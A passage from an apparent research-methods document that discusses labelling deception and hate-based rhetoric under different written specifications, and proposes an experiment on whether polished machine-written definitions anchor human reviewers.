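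Reused transcripts may underrepresent some kinds of deception, because the scenario writer was trying to provoke only the kinds in the original definition. Trivial lies, for example, might be rare in those conversations but common elsewhere. The team should therefore also generate new scenarios from each definition and report those results separately, since both the definition and the scenarios will have changed.

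Agarwal and colleagues already have labels for the same Gab posts under three specs of hate-based rhetoric, from the recoverability test. If they added a rule for turning slot values into a verdict, they could calculate what share of the posts is hateful under each spec. The sample was chosen to include many hateful posts, so these shares wouldn't represent Gab as a whole, but they would show how much the result depends on the choice of spec.

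### Whether a polished draft sways its reviewers

A person can take responsibility for a machine-written definition only if they would have rejected a bad one. A fluent draft may make them less likely to reject it because of anchoring, the tendency of later judgements to stay close to a first proposal. A reviewer given a draft with seven patterns may improve the wording of all seven without asking whether there should be an eighth, or whether the concept needs a different structure.

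Two earlier results are consistent with this. People in the erasure workshops tended to approve the finished definition, and the tutoring experts gained almost nothing by editing a model's revisions. But the workshop definition came from people, not a model, and participants may have approved it because it was good. Neither study isolated the effect of seeing a draft first.

The expert review of the six specs is evidence against this. Agarwal and colleagues showed the experts the specs in random order, and most of the machine-written ones received the lowest mark for clarity despite their polished formatting. However, the experts had many hours and a fixed set of questions to guide them, and they were judging definitions rather than choosing one to use.

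Participants in the erasure workshops gave their own definitions before seeing the finished one, which could limit anchoring. This order also let Nguyen and colleagues compare what people had said unprompted with what they accepted later. A team reviewing a machine draft could do the same by asking each reviewer for a one-paragraph definition and a few borderline cases before reading it.

An experiment could test whether writing their own definitions first, or seeing a rival draft, helps reviewers notice what a spec leaves out. Researchers would take a careful spec for hate-based rhetoric, delete one important pattern, such as identity erasure, and randomly assign reviewers to three groups. One group would edit the incomplete spec straight away. Another would write their own definitions before editing it. The third would receive the spec along with a rival draft that divides the concept differently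 but also lacks the deleted pattern. The researchers would then count how many people in each group restored the pattern. Giving some reviewers the same content as rough notes would show whether fluent writing itself affects the result.
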